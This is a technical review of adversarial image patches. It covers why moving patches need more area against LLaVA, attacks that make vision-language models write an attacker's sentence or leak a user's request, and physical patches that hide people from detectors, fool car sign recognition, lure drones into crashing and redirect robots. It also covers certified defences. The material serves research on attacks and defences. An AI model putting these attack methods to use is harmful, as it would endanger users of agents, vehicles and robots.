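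Suppose a patch of four values has weights (2, −1, 1, −2) on the left of the image and (2, 1, −1, −2) on the right. The best gain for either position alone is 6. The inner weights cancel when averaged, leaving (2, 0, 0, −2), so a patch that has to work in both positions gains only 4. If further pixels had similar weights, the patch would need six values instead of four to gain 6 again.

Now suppose there are N positions, and all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Averaging N such weights makes them smaller by a factor of √N, because positive and negative weights largely cancel out. If m is the average size of a single weight, ignoring its sign, then:

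best average gain = n · m / √N

With 16 positions, the gain falls to a quarter, and the attacker needs four times as many pixels to restore it.

| Independent positions | Gain at equal area | Area for equal gain | Area if a stationary patch needs 7.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1× | 7.2% |
| 4 | 50% | 2× | 14.3% |
| 16 | 25% | 4× | 28.7% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 8× | 57.4% |
| 256 | 6.3% | 16× | impossible |

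With 16 positions, the gain at each position is also close to the average. For a square patch 100 pixels wide, which has 30,000 colour values, the gain at a single position would typically differ from the average by about 3%.

A perfectly shift-invariant model applies the same weights wherever the patch lands. Averaging the weights over positions therefore changes nothing, and a moving patch works as well as a fixed patch of the same size.

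Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula that covers the cases in between. They studied models with several outputs, such as a depth map and object labels, which an attacker wants to disrupt together with one faint change to the image. If the gradients for M tasks all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their theorem makes the model's vulnerability proportional to:

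√( (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M )

The formula gives 1/√M for uncorrelated tasks and no loss for identical ones. Applied to positions instead of tasks, it gives the gain of a moving patch relative to a stationary one. As the number of positions grows, this relative gain levels off at √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between positions, so even a slight correlation keeps the area ratio from exceeding 1/√ρ. The ratios of 4 to 16 for LLaVA would correspond to correlations of about 0.06 to 0.004.

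The theorem assumes very small changes to the image, but a patch changes its pixels a lot. Mao and colleagues also measured the cancellation in a trained network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The joint gradient shrank as they included more output pixels in the attack.

The fourfold increase for 16 positions also assumes that the amount each pixel can change is limited separately. Godfrey and colleagues instead tested attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Success then depended on the square root of the share of values the attacker controlled. Under such a limit, 16 positions would require 16 times as many pixels. A patch has a limit for each pixel, so the fourfold figure is the relevant one.

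### The same pixels in different places

Finished patches failed in the shift tests when they were moved by one pixel, which shows that a patch can be fitted very closely to its position. The tests don't measure how much success an attacker loses by looking for a pattern that works in every position, since such a pattern may look quite different from one fitted to a single position.

For ordinary pictures, position has a moderate effect on accuracy. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine photographs in a three-by-three grid and asked vision-language models whether any photograph matched a caption. They tested 10,000 captions, putting the matching photograph in each of the nine places. Depending on the place, accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 77.8% for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 80.0% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL.

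Zhu and colleagues then pasted single photographs at different positions on a white background and measured the similarity between the caption and the visual features passed to the language model. The similarity hardly changed with position. They conclude that the bias arises in the language model, where each image token can draw only on the tokens before it.

If the image encoder treats ordinary content similarly at every position, the conflict between positions mainly affects fine patterns, and an attacker could avoid much of it by using coarser or more meaningful content. But this test moved pictures by a third of the image at a time, so it didn't measure the effect of one-pixel shifts. A similarity score can also miss small differences that matter when the attacker needs an exact sentence.

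The TAPDreamer experiments on robots help locate the conflict by measuring how far a patch's effect spreads inside the image encoder. Before the encoder's attention layer, less than 1% of the change caused by the patch lay outside the patch's region. After the layer, 71% lay outside it, and the change was nearly identical at all the distant locations. With a random patch of the same size, about 99% of the change stayed inside the patch's region.

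The optimised patch affected the whole image uniformly, even though copies of it in other corners had almost no effect. The researchers closely reproduced the effect in new scenes by inserting stored attention keys and values at the patch's location. This suggests that the main difficulty for a moving patch on this model would be producing suitable keys and values wherever it lands. Once it did, the effect might spread regardless of position.

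### How many demands one pattern can meet

A single pattern can sometimes meet conflicting demands. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) optimised one pattern of noise to add to many images, with a separate random target category for each image. On ResNet50, with 224 by 224 pixel images, 200 optimisation steps produced a single pattern that made the model assign every image to its target category, in batches of up to about 160 images.

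Fort explains this by counting regions. Suppose a classifier has C categories and each image is surrounded by K regions in which the classifier confidently gives some label. A random change has a 1/C chance of giving one image its target label and a (1/C)ⁿ chance of doing so for all n images, so K must be at least Cⁿ. For 100 images and 1,000 categories, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions. With that many regions available, some pattern is likely to give every image its target label, although the count doesn't limit how visible that pattern may be.

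A moving patch has an easier task in one respect, because it has to produce the same answer at every position. Another of Fort's tests is closer to this case. He optimised a pattern so that a photograph of a bird would be classified as "nematode" when the pattern was added at any strength from 1 to 60 times the original. The label held at strengths between the trained ones and up to about 160 times the original. A pattern optimised to produce one answer under many related conditions can therefore also work under conditions it was not optimised for.

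He also made 64 copies of one image and added different random noise to each. When the noise was weak, no single pattern could make the model put the copies in 64 different categories, because the copies were almost identical. Similarity helps a moving patch, because positions at which the model responds alike count as one requirement. The task is therefore easier than meeting 4,225 separate requirements, one for each possible position of a 160-pixel patch.

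*Multi-attacks* also provides evidence that extra pixels help. Fort optimised patterns at lower resolutions and enlarged the altered images to 224 by 224 pixels. The pattern always covered the whole image, so only the number of adjustable values changed. Higher resolutions allowed more simultaneous attacks, and the number of attacks seemed to grow with the logarithm of the resolution.

With this logarithmic growth, each doubling of the number of pixels adds only a constant number of positions, whereas in the linear model it lets a patch handle four times as many independent positions. In the later experiments on language-model activations, Fort found that doubling the number of controlled values doubled the number of prompts. The three rates come from different tasks, and Fort judged the logarithm by eye, so none of them can be applied directly to patches. But they show that the number of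 pixels a moving patch needs could grow much faster than √N.

His results also show a weakness of averaging. With batches larger than 160, the optimiser redirected more images in total but not every image in the batch, probably because it favoured the easier ones. An optimiser that averages over patch positions could likewise favour the easier positions. A moving patch with an average success rate of 98% across 4,225 positions might fail occasionally at many of them, or fail every time at about 85.

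### Time, luck and location

The moving patches for LLaVA may have needed more area only because Bailey and colleagues stopped the optimiser after 12 hours. If gradients from different positions cancel out, a moving patch has a lower best possible gain, and the optimiser also approaches it more slowly because the useful part of each step is smaller. Results under a fixed time limit combine both effects.

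Aichberger and colleagues made their attacks on computer-use agents work on new requests and screens without enlarging the patch, but this took many more optimisation steps, each processing eight combinations of request and screen. If each step for a single screen processed one combination, the total computation rose by a factor of about 270 for the desktop and 75 for the social media page.

This makes it plausible that a 120-pixel moving patch would have worked with longer optimisation. But the altered region never moved in those experiments, and it may have been larger than necessary for an attack on a single screen. Longer optimisation can make up for a smaller area only if the smaller patch has unused capacity.

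An unlucky run could also explain the failure at 120 pixels. In the robot experiments in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, results varied most between runs at sizes where success was rising steeply, so one failed run is weak evidence about that size. Luck is less likely to explain the whole gap between stationary and moving patches, because the gap also appeared when the goal was to leak the user's request. In that case, a stationary 80-pixel patch did better than a moving 200-pixel one.

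The fixed position may also have been unusually good. *InfraPatch* gives an idea of how much this could matter by comparing patches at a searched position with patches optimised for a single random position. Both kinds covered about 5% of the image.

| Model | Searched position | Random but known position |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2% | 88.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 86.0% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 99.9% |

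An average position was only slightly worse than a good one, and the search for a good position also had up to 40 more optimisation steps. On these models, a random position weakens the attack only slightly if the attacker knows it in advance. If the same is true of the LLaVA version that Bailey and colleagues attacked, most of the gap between fixed and moving patches comes from needing one pattern that works in every position.

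### Large patches have less room to move

A patch with side s in a 224-pixel image can shift by at most 224 − s pixels along each axis. If s is greater than 112, the patch covers a central square with side 2s − 224 wherever it is placed. The table gives both values for the three moving patches tested on LLaVA.

| Patch side | Largest shift per axis | Possible positions | Area always covered |
|---|---|---|---|
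| 120 pixels | 104 pixels | 11,025 | 16 × 16 pixels (0.5%) |
| 160 pixels | 64 pixels | 4,225 | 96 × 96 pixels (18%) |
| 200 pixels | 24 pixels | 625 | 176 × 176 pixels (62%) |

Enlarging a moving patch gives it more pixels and fewer positions where it has to work. The jump in attack success from 0% to 98% between 120 and 160 pixels could come from either change.

The moving patch always covers the central square, but a different part of the pattern lands there each time, so the square does not act as a stationary patch. Only a uniform or repeating pattern would look the same after a shift. For example, a pattern that repeats every 14 pixels, the width of the squares LLaVA divides an image into, can line up with the grid in only 196 ways, but it would leave the attacker only 588 colour values to adjust.

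A larger patch has less room to move within the image, which makes large moving patches easier to optimise. Without this effect, the measured ratio of moving to fixed patch area would be at least as high, so the loss of room doesn't explain why moving patches need more area.

If the positions were completely independent, the linear model would give a moving patch a gain proportional to s² / (225 − s), because there are (225 − s)² positions. A moving patch 200 pixels wide would then have a gain of 40,000 / 25 = 1,600, the same as a stationary patch 40 pixels wide. But the moving patch produced the fixed sentence 99% of the time, while the stationary one never did. LLaVA must therefore respond similarly to at least some patterns at different positions.

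A correlation of 0.02 between positions fits the results much better. The moving patches of 120, 160 and 200 pixels would then be as strong as stationary patches of about 45, 60 and 77 pixels, which agrees with the measured success rates for both the fixed sentence and the leaked request. At this correlation, the smaller range of movement makes little difference, because the similarity between positions already limits the penalty to a factor of about 7. The fit is not strong evidence, since the correlation was chosen to match six results, several of which are 0% or close to 100%. The formula also uses the same correlation for every pair of positions, although neighbouring positions are probably more alike than distant ones.

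### Covering the rest of the picture

A 160-pixel patch hides half of the screenshot, so the hidden content can no longer offset the patch's effect on the model's answer. Covering part of an image can seriously harm performance on some tasks. In the TAPDreamer experiments, a random patch lowered the robot's average success in the LIBERO simulator from 97.65% to 81.45%, while the optimised patch lowered it to zero. With the random patch, success on long tasks fell to 72.2%.

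Covering the picture can't by itself make a model write a particular sentence. In the infrared experiments, grey patches of the same area as the optimised ones never produced the chosen target. The attacker also doesn't have to hide much of the screenshot. A 60-pixel stationary patch left 93% of it visible and still succeeded 95% of the time.

Hiding the screenshot could still help a moving patch whose pattern is only just strong enough. Bailey and colleagues used the same screenshot throughout, so their results can't rule this out. A simple test would be to place a moving patch of 120 pixels on a plain grey background. If the patch then reliably made the model write the sentence, competition from the screenshot would explain part of the extra area a moving patch needs.

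### Moving patches that cover 13%

Shao's moving patches forced a chosen label while covering about 13% of the image, so a moving patch doesn't always need half of the image. Shao did not optimise stationary patches for the same models and labels, so these results don't show whether a moving patch needs more area than a stationary one. If stationary patches could force the same labels with 2% of the image, the moving patches would need about 6 times the area, close to the ratio for LLaVA.

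The object-detector experiments of Pavlitskaya and colleagues are better evidence that moving patches don't always need a much larger area. At the same area, their moving patches were about three quarters as effective as the stationary patch, and a small increase in area could make up the difference. They attacked a convolutional network, which is closer to the shift-invariant case. If the argument is right, a moving patch should need less extra area against such networks, though the difference in goals could also explain the result.

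### Whether the features have to be recognisable

Bailey and colleagues suggest that moving patches "must rely on high level features" that the model interprets the same way everywhere. The linear model supports part of this idea. Suppose each weight is the sum of a part shared by all positions and a part that varies independently between them. Averaging over many positions removes most of the varying part, so the best patch depends increasingly on the shared part.

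Words and objects are plausible examples of shared features, especially since Zhu and colleagues found that the encoder's description of a photograph stays stable when the photograph moves. But a feature, such as a repeating texture, can work in any position without being recognisable to people. Shao's patches kept nearly all of their effect when their colours changed but their texture did not. The evidence supports the claim that moving patches use features that tolerate shifts, but it doesn't show that these features must be recognisable.

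Recognisable shapes could also be a side effect of coarser detail. A one-pixel shift disturbs a noise-like pattern almost everywhere, but it changes a pattern of blocks several pixels wide only at the edges of the blocks. A stationary patch of 60 by 60 pixels contains 3,600 pixels that the attacker can set separately. A patch of 160 by 160 pixels has room for the same number of blocks, each about 2.7 pixels wide. The extra area might then be used to make the details coarser rather than to add more of them. This would also fit the finding that moving patches survive noise and JPEG compression, both of which damage fine detail most.

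If the words in the patches do control the output, a moving patch might also need half of the image to make its words large enough for the encoder to recognise. In the CLIP experiments described earlier, a written label had to cover more than half of the photograph to work as well as an optimised 64-pixel square. If legibility is the reason for the larger area, the number of positions would matter only because it leads the optimiser to produce text.

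### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct experiment would keep the patch size constant and vary how far the patch can shift. For example, researchers could centre a 100-pixel patch in LLaVA's input and shift it at random by up to k pixels in each direction. The patch would have one possible position for k = 0, nine for k = 1, 225 for k = 7 and 15,625 for k = 62, the largest possible value. It would always have the same number of free pixels and hide the same share of the picture.

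If alignment with the token grid is the main problem, success should fall until k reaches about 7, where the shifts cover every possible alignment with the 14-pixel squares, and then level off. If position in the image also matters, success should keep falling. A second series that shifts the patch only by multiples of 14 pixels would test the effect of position without changing the alignment.

Researchers could use the same setup to test the optimiser by starting with a stationary patch and gradually increasing k. They would use several random starts and continue until the loss stops falling. If this produced a working patch where direct optimisation had failed, the earlier failure would have been due to the search. Researchers should record the probability of each target token as well as exact matches, to detect partial progress.

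Researchers could compute the gradient for the same patch at several hundred positions and average the correlation between pairs, ρ. This would take less computation than a test on a finished moving patch. The linear model predicts that a moving patch needs about 1/√ρ times the area of a fixed one, so a ratio of 7 would require a correlation of about 0.02. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement during optimisation, because the correlation may rise as the patch comes to rely on features that work at every position.

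Other controls could separate the effects that normally grow with patch size:

| Change to the patch | What stays the same | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Let only the central 120 pixels of a 160-pixel square vary, and keep the border grey | Range of movement and hidden area | Whether the extra free pixels matter |
| Build a 160-pixel patch from blocks 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide | Range of movement and hidden area | How much fine detail the attack needs |
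| Remove all coarse detail during optimisation | Size and range of movement | Whether a moving patch can work without readable words or large shapes |
| Optimise for 1, 4, 16 and 64 widely spaced positions, and test at those positions | Size and hidden area | Whether the gain falls with the square root of N |

Another test would be to modify the model with Zhu and colleagues' method, which adds information about the whole image to every image token before the language model processes it. In their grid test, the method raised LLaVA-v1.6's accuracy and narrowed its range across positions from 11.9 to 8.2 percentage points. If differences in the language model's responses contribute to the conflict, moving patches should need less extra area on the modified model. Making a model more reliable for ordinary users could then also make it easier to attack with a patch in an unknown position.

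## Patches that move in the physical world

In the experiments with random placement, a patch stays at one random position in the image for each test. A printed patch filmed by a moving camera moves through the picture from frame to frame. As a car drives towards it, the patch grows, drifts towards the edge of the picture, tilts and passes through shade, all at the same time. Neighbouring frames also look alike, so a patch that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. Expectation over transformation prepares a pattern for many sizes, angles and positions, but it samples them independently, and the order in which they appear to the camera can determine whether the attack has any effect.

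### Apparent size

For a patch that faces the camera, the size in the image follows a simple rule:

side in pixels = focal length in pixels × width of the patch / distance

The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. The table applies the rule to a patch 0.5 metres wide and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels that records frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels. The last column assumes that a detector shrinks each frame to a width of 416 pixels.

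| Distance | Side in the camera frame | Share of the frame | Side in the detector's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 100 pixels | 1.1% | 33 pixels |
| 10 m | 50 pixels | 0.27% | 16 pixels |
| 20 m | 25 pixels | 0.07% | 8 pixels |

Doubling the patch's distance from the camera halves its side in the image and quarters its area. Turning the patch away from the camera by an angle θ multiplies its width by cos θ, so at 60 degrees the patch 5 metres away is 50 pixels wide instead of 100. Movement also blurs the patch. If someone carries it past the camera at 1.5 metres per second, 5 metres away, it crosses 300 pixels per second, and an exposure of a hundredth of a second blurs it across three pixels.

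By the same rule, this patch would cover 7% of the frame from 2 metres away and 51% from 73 centimetres. Patches covering those percentages of a screenshot, not a photograph, made LLaVA write the attacker's sentence. If a photographed patch also had to cover 51% of the frame, a poster 10 metres away would have to be almost 7 metres wide.

Distance matters less when a patch only has to hide the person or car carrying it. The patch and its carrier shrink together in the image, so the patch still covers the same share of the carrier's bounding box, and the attack weakens mainly because the camera loses fine detail. But a patch that has to hide everything in view covers a smaller share of the image as it moves away.

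### Patches on people

Thys and colleagues printed their patch, held it in front of the body and filmed the result. They found that it worked quite well but give no success rate for the printed version, so the 26.46% recall they report applies only to simulated patches. Holding the patch in the right place seemed to be quite important. During optimisation, the program always put it at the centre of the person's bounding box, and in the simulated tests the detector tended to find people whose patch was off-centre. A patch held this way moves across the image with the person carrying it but stays nearly still relative to that person.

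A T-shirt also wrinkles as its wearer walks. To measure this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, filmed people in shirts printed with a checkerboard, whose corners show how each part of the cloth moves between frames. They matched the corners across frames to compute smooth warps, called thin plate splines, and applied these warps to the adversarial pattern during optimisation, along with the usual changes in size, angle and brightness. They then printed the pattern on a shirt, filmed people walking in it, and counted the frames in which the detector YOLOv2 missed the wearer.

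| Pattern on the shirt | Success in simulation | Success on film |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised with cloth warps | 74% | 57% |
| Optimised without cloth warps | 48% | 37% |
| Earlier patch designed for cardboard | 24% | 18% |

For the cardboard patch in the last row, Xu and colleagues reran the method of Thys and colleagues on their own footage at the same size. A pattern optimised for a flat surface therefore loses much of its effect on cloth, even when it covers as much of the body.

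The shirt could still work when its wearer moved. With the camera one to two metres away, it worked in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when the wearer crouched and 32% when the wearer sat, a position that covers more of the pattern. It worked well up to 4 metres away and at angles up to 20 degrees. At 30 degrees, success dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

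Patches also weakened with distance in newer tests. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed 30 kinds of printed patch at distances of up to 9 metres and in five levels of light. The undefended detector's average precision rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at the longest, so the patches did much less damage from far away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and its patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Many surveillance cameras are further than that from the people they film, so a high success rate at this distance is weak evidence that the patch would fool them.

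### Clothes that work from every side

A single patch on the chest disappears from the camera's view when the wearer turns around, and at intermediate angles only a strip of it is visible. Hu, Huang and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022). Covering the garment with copies of an ordinary patch solves it only partly, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies, and the patch was not optimised for those combinations.

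Their solution is a tile that repeats across the cloth and works through any window cut from it. They treat the tile's opposite edges as joined, like the surface of a doughnut. At each optimisation step, the program cuts out a window at a random place, which may cross a join, and adjusts the tile so that this window better hides a person. The tile holds the input to a convolutional generator rather than an image, and the generator turns that input into a pattern of any size. The method is equivalent to optimising a moving patch, except that the window moves and the pattern stays still. Repetition makes the task easier because every view of the cloth is a shifted view of one tile.

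Hu and colleagues had the cloth made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned slowly in a circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The clothes significantly lowered several detectors' performance. This test is stricter than filming people from the front because it includes the angles at which an ordinary patch is out of view.

Zhang and colleagues put an adversarial pattern on a shirt and trousers. They optimised the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person and shifted all of it at random over the body at each step, so that it would not depend on how the cloth was cut or hung. When two people wearing the clothes turned in front of the camera, the detector Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.06% of images. The same clothes succeeded against nine defended detectors in more than 64.84% of images.

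These rates are much higher than the 57% for the T-shirt, but the detectors and success thresholds differ, and the clothes cover far more of the body. Repetition and area increase together here, as they did in Niederhut's shirt experiment. A fair comparison would put an ordinary patch and a repeating pattern on equal areas of cloth and record both from the front, where the viewing angle hides no part of either.

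### Screens that change with the viewing angle

A screen can show a different patch for each viewing angle, which gives the attacker back some of the advantage of a known position. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to a parked car and filmed it from four metres away while walking around it. They counted the frames in which YOLOv2 did not label the car as a car. With one screen on the back, the best patch succeeded in 43% of frames. A second screen on the left side raised this to 74%.

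They then divided the range of angles into parts, optimised separate patches for each part, and switched between the patches by hand during filming. The table gives results for two of the losses Thys and colleagues had compared: the class score alone, and the class score multiplied by the object score (the combined loss).

| Number of patches shown in turn | Back of the car, class loss | Back of the car, combined loss | Left side, combined loss |
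|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 74% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 68% | 12% |
| 3 | 35% | 64% | – |
| 4 | 17% | 52% | – |

Switching helped in one case and hurt in the others. In principle it can't hurt, by the same inequality as for known and unknown positions, so the losses must come from the optimisation, the timing of the switches or chance. Each split also leaves each patch with fewer of the only 471 training frames, so the patches may have overfitted.

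In an underground car park, Hoory and colleagues reached 80% over a quarter circle around the car by combining the best settings for the back and the side. Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the best result fell to 23.2% because sunlight reflected off the screens. The patches also worked less well on other cars, reaching 71% on a Fiat and 51% on a Toyota.

In many of the successes, the detector called the car a bus or a truck, which would hardly matter in traffic. When the researchers counted those labels as failures and optimised new patches to avoid them, the success rate over the quarter circle was 72%. In a simulated test of screen size, a screen covering 15% of the back of the car succeeded in over 90% of frames. Smaller screens did much worse and larger ones only slightly better, so the success rate levels off as size increases, as it does for digital patches.

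### Patches beside the object

A patch can hide objects that are far from it. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) optimised a patch to make YOLOv3 miss every object in view. During optimisation, they placed it at random positions and varied its side from 80 to 120 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, or 3.7% to 8.3% of the area. At random positions in new images, it lowered the detector's mean average precision from 40.9% to 7.2%. The earlier DPatch attack had cut accuracy to almost nothing, but it used colour values that no ordinary image can contain. When Lee and Kolter restricted DPatch to valid colours, the detector still scored 26.8%.

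They printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam. Objects that moved around the scene still vanished from the detector's output, as long as the patch stayed still. When the patch was at the side of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed on objects that the detector recognised with enough confidence. The size needed therefore depended on the patch's position, even though the optimisation had covered every position. The demonstration includes no success rates, and it moved the objects more than the patch, so it is weak evidence about patches that physically move.

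*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) suggests that patches beside an object lose more of their effect when printed than patches on it. The off-car patch did best in simulation, but the on-car patch generally did best after printing. Attacks were measured by a confidence score, with lower values meaning a stronger attack. On-car patches had mean scores of 0.286 and 0.343 on moving cars, in the lower half of the range for all physical tests (0.197 to 0.746), so the patches still had an effect while the cars were moving.

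### From frames to encounters

Most of the figures so far are success rates per frame, including the 84.8% that Eykholt and colleagues measured from a moving car. A sign that a car drives past, or a person who walks past a camera, appears in many frames, which together make up one encounter. The success rate per encounter depends on how the system combines those frames.

Suppose a patch hides an object in a certain share of frames, independently in each frame. A system that takes a majority vote over nine frames misses the object if the patch works in at least five of them, while a system that retains the object after a single detection misses it only if the patch works in all nine.

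| Object hidden per frame | Hidden after a majority vote | Hidden from a system that needs one detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 73% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 39% |

Taking a majority vote across frames raises the success rate of attacks that work in more than half the frames and lowers it for those that work in less than half. A system that remembers any object it detects in even one frame defeats most hiding attacks, but it helps attacks that make it see something that isn't there. If a patch produces a false stop sign in 40% of frames, and frames are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of nine frames will contain it.

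Real frames are far from independent. If a patch worked in either all frames of an encounter or none, all three columns would be the same. Actual encounters fall between independence and this all-or-nothing case, so the average per frame isn't enough to calculate the success rate per encounter.

A tracker links detections across frames and keeps an object's box for a short time after the detector loses the object. To hide an object that the tracker already follows, a patch has to fool the detector continuously for longer than that time, so its longest unbroken run of success matters more than its average success rate.

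*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test filmed from a car as it drove towards a person holding a printed patch, from 20 metres away until it reached the person. When the person held blank paper, the detector reliably found them with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, the detector failed completely, and the person stayed hidden for longer than with patches from competing methods. The car drove at about 7 kilometres per hour, so the approach took around ten seconds, or 300 frames. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would last 1.4 seconds, with fewer frames and more motion blur.

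### Traffic signs and cars on the market

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether printed patches can hide signs from cars that people can buy. They drove four models from popular brands past patched signs on a rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs. They rebuilt three published attacks and optimised each on two open detectors, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and patch. They had no access to the cars' software, so every attack had to transfer from those detectors.

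Two combinations worked in all three attempts, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Three attempts are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three times in one case out of eight, but 28 complete failures make a high overall rate very unlikely.

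Wang and colleagues propose that the cars' memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and kept it there until they had passed its location. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it after about three seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work during the whole approach.

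The researchers turned this into a formula. Divide the approach, of length d, into n stretches, and let fᵢ be the share of frames in stretch i in which the patch hides the sign. If the car drives at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign, it has about d/(vt) chances to do so:

success per encounter = product over i of fᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

For a false sign, one success is enough, so the formula becomes 1 minus the product of (1 − fᵢ) to the same power. The next table shows the first formula's results for the three hiding attacks on stop signs, with white-box access to a detector. RP2 is the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, adapted for detectors, and SIB and FTE are later methods.

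| Distance to the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average per frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Per encounter | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The last row averages over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorising times of up to one second. For example, if a car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) needs a full second to memorise a sign, the exponent is 30 / (6 × 13.4 × 1) = 0.37, and the RP2 patch hides the sign in 15% of encounters. If the car needs only half a second, the patch hides the sign in 2% of encounters.

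RP2 and SIB work best from far away, unlike the patches on people, which work best up close. Perhaps a distant sign looks so small that the detector can barely find it, so a weak disturbance is enough to prevent detection. This is a disadvantage for an attacker, because the car can still detect the sign over the last 20 metres, which take about 1.5 seconds at 30 miles per hour.

The formula treats the stretches as independent. But a patch that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next, so the real success rates per encounter may be higher. Memory also can't explain all the failures in the car park. One of the four cars did not remember signs in the memory test, yet no attack worked on it, and both successes were against a car that did remember them. For these cars, poor transfer may have mattered at least as much as memory.

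Memory in a sign-recognition system helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a false sign. With white-box access, the SIB method for making signs appear succeeds in an estimated 87.6% of encounters, compared with 45.1% for its method for hiding them. When the patches must transfer to other models, the estimates fall to 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

### A drone that flies towards the patch

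In the tests on cars and people, the camera's path didn't depend on the patch. A drone that follows a person adjusts its path to what it sees, so each time the patch fools the tracker, it changes what the camera sees next. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) use this feedback to pull drones towards an umbrella with an adversarial pattern. Such drones often judge distance by the size of the tracker's box around the person. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward until the box returns to its usual size.

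The projection formula gives the distance at which the drone will stop. If the pattern shrinks the tracker's box to a fraction r of its correct side length, the box regains its usual size when the drone is at r times the original distance, so a drone that normally stays 10 metres away would stop at 5 metres if r is one half. To bring it within a metre, the pattern has to shrink the box to a tenth of its correct side length while the umbrella grows tenfold in the picture. Xie and colleagues therefore optimise the pattern to keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches.

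They built a drone with a tracker whose weights they knew. In their flight tests, the umbrella always drew the drone close enough for someone to catch it, attack its sensors or make it crash. The attack also affected three commercial drones (the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1) without access to their software, and demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. The pattern looks larger and sharper as the drone approaches, which can help the attacker, whereas a car approaching a sign gets more chances to detect the sign.

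### A printed patch on a robot's table

Attack success can be counted in another way when robots plan before they act. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language-action models that write out a plan before acting, such as a subtask, a path or a box around the object to grasp. Their patch makes the model produce the attacker's plan, and a second loss term pushes the robot's movements to follow that plan. In one scenario, the user asks for a carrot and the robot picks up a knife.

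In simulation, the effect on one of the models, MolmoAct, depended on the size of the patch. With a patch size of about 1.9%, the robot mostly followed the user's request. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and with larger patches it increasingly did what the attacker wanted.

For the physical test, Huang and colleagues laid a printed patch flat on the table in front of a robot controlled by another model, GraspVLA. They calibrated the print's colours and the mapping from the table's surface to the camera image, so the test was close to one with a stationary patch in a known position. The patch changed the robot's plan for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot went on to complete the attacker's task in only 5.

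The 87% and 33% figures come from the same 15 trials, and quoting only the 87% would make the attack look far more dangerous than the 33% rate of complete success does. With so few trials, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. In simulation, the attack made GraspVLA complete the attacker's task in 76% of trials, though on a wider set of tasks.

The researchers then used the patch as a tablecloth, with objects covering parts of it, and ran 50 trials with each of two versions. The version optimised pixel by pixel made the robot complete the attacker's task in 19 trials (38%). The other, which a small network had generated to look more like an ordinary picture, did so in 17 (34%). These rates are about the same as for the uncovered patch, so covering part of the pattern did not noticeably weaken the attack. The attack also kept working when the researchers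 added, removed or rearranged objects on the cloth, but the cloth itself stayed where they had calibrated it.

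## What defences can guarantee at each patch size

The attack success rates reported so far are for patches that particular optimisers found, so a better optimiser could raise them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a size the defender states can change a given prediction, whatever pixels the patch contains. Researchers measure these defences by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the defended model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. Certified accuracy falls as the stated patch size grows.

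### Counting votes from narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, get their proof by counting votes:

1. Keep one vertical band of the image, b pixels wide, and blank out the rest.
2. Run a classifier trained on such bands and record its label as one vote.
3. Repeat this for every starting column. Bands wrap around the edge, so an image w pixels wide gives w votes.
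4. Output the label with the most votes.

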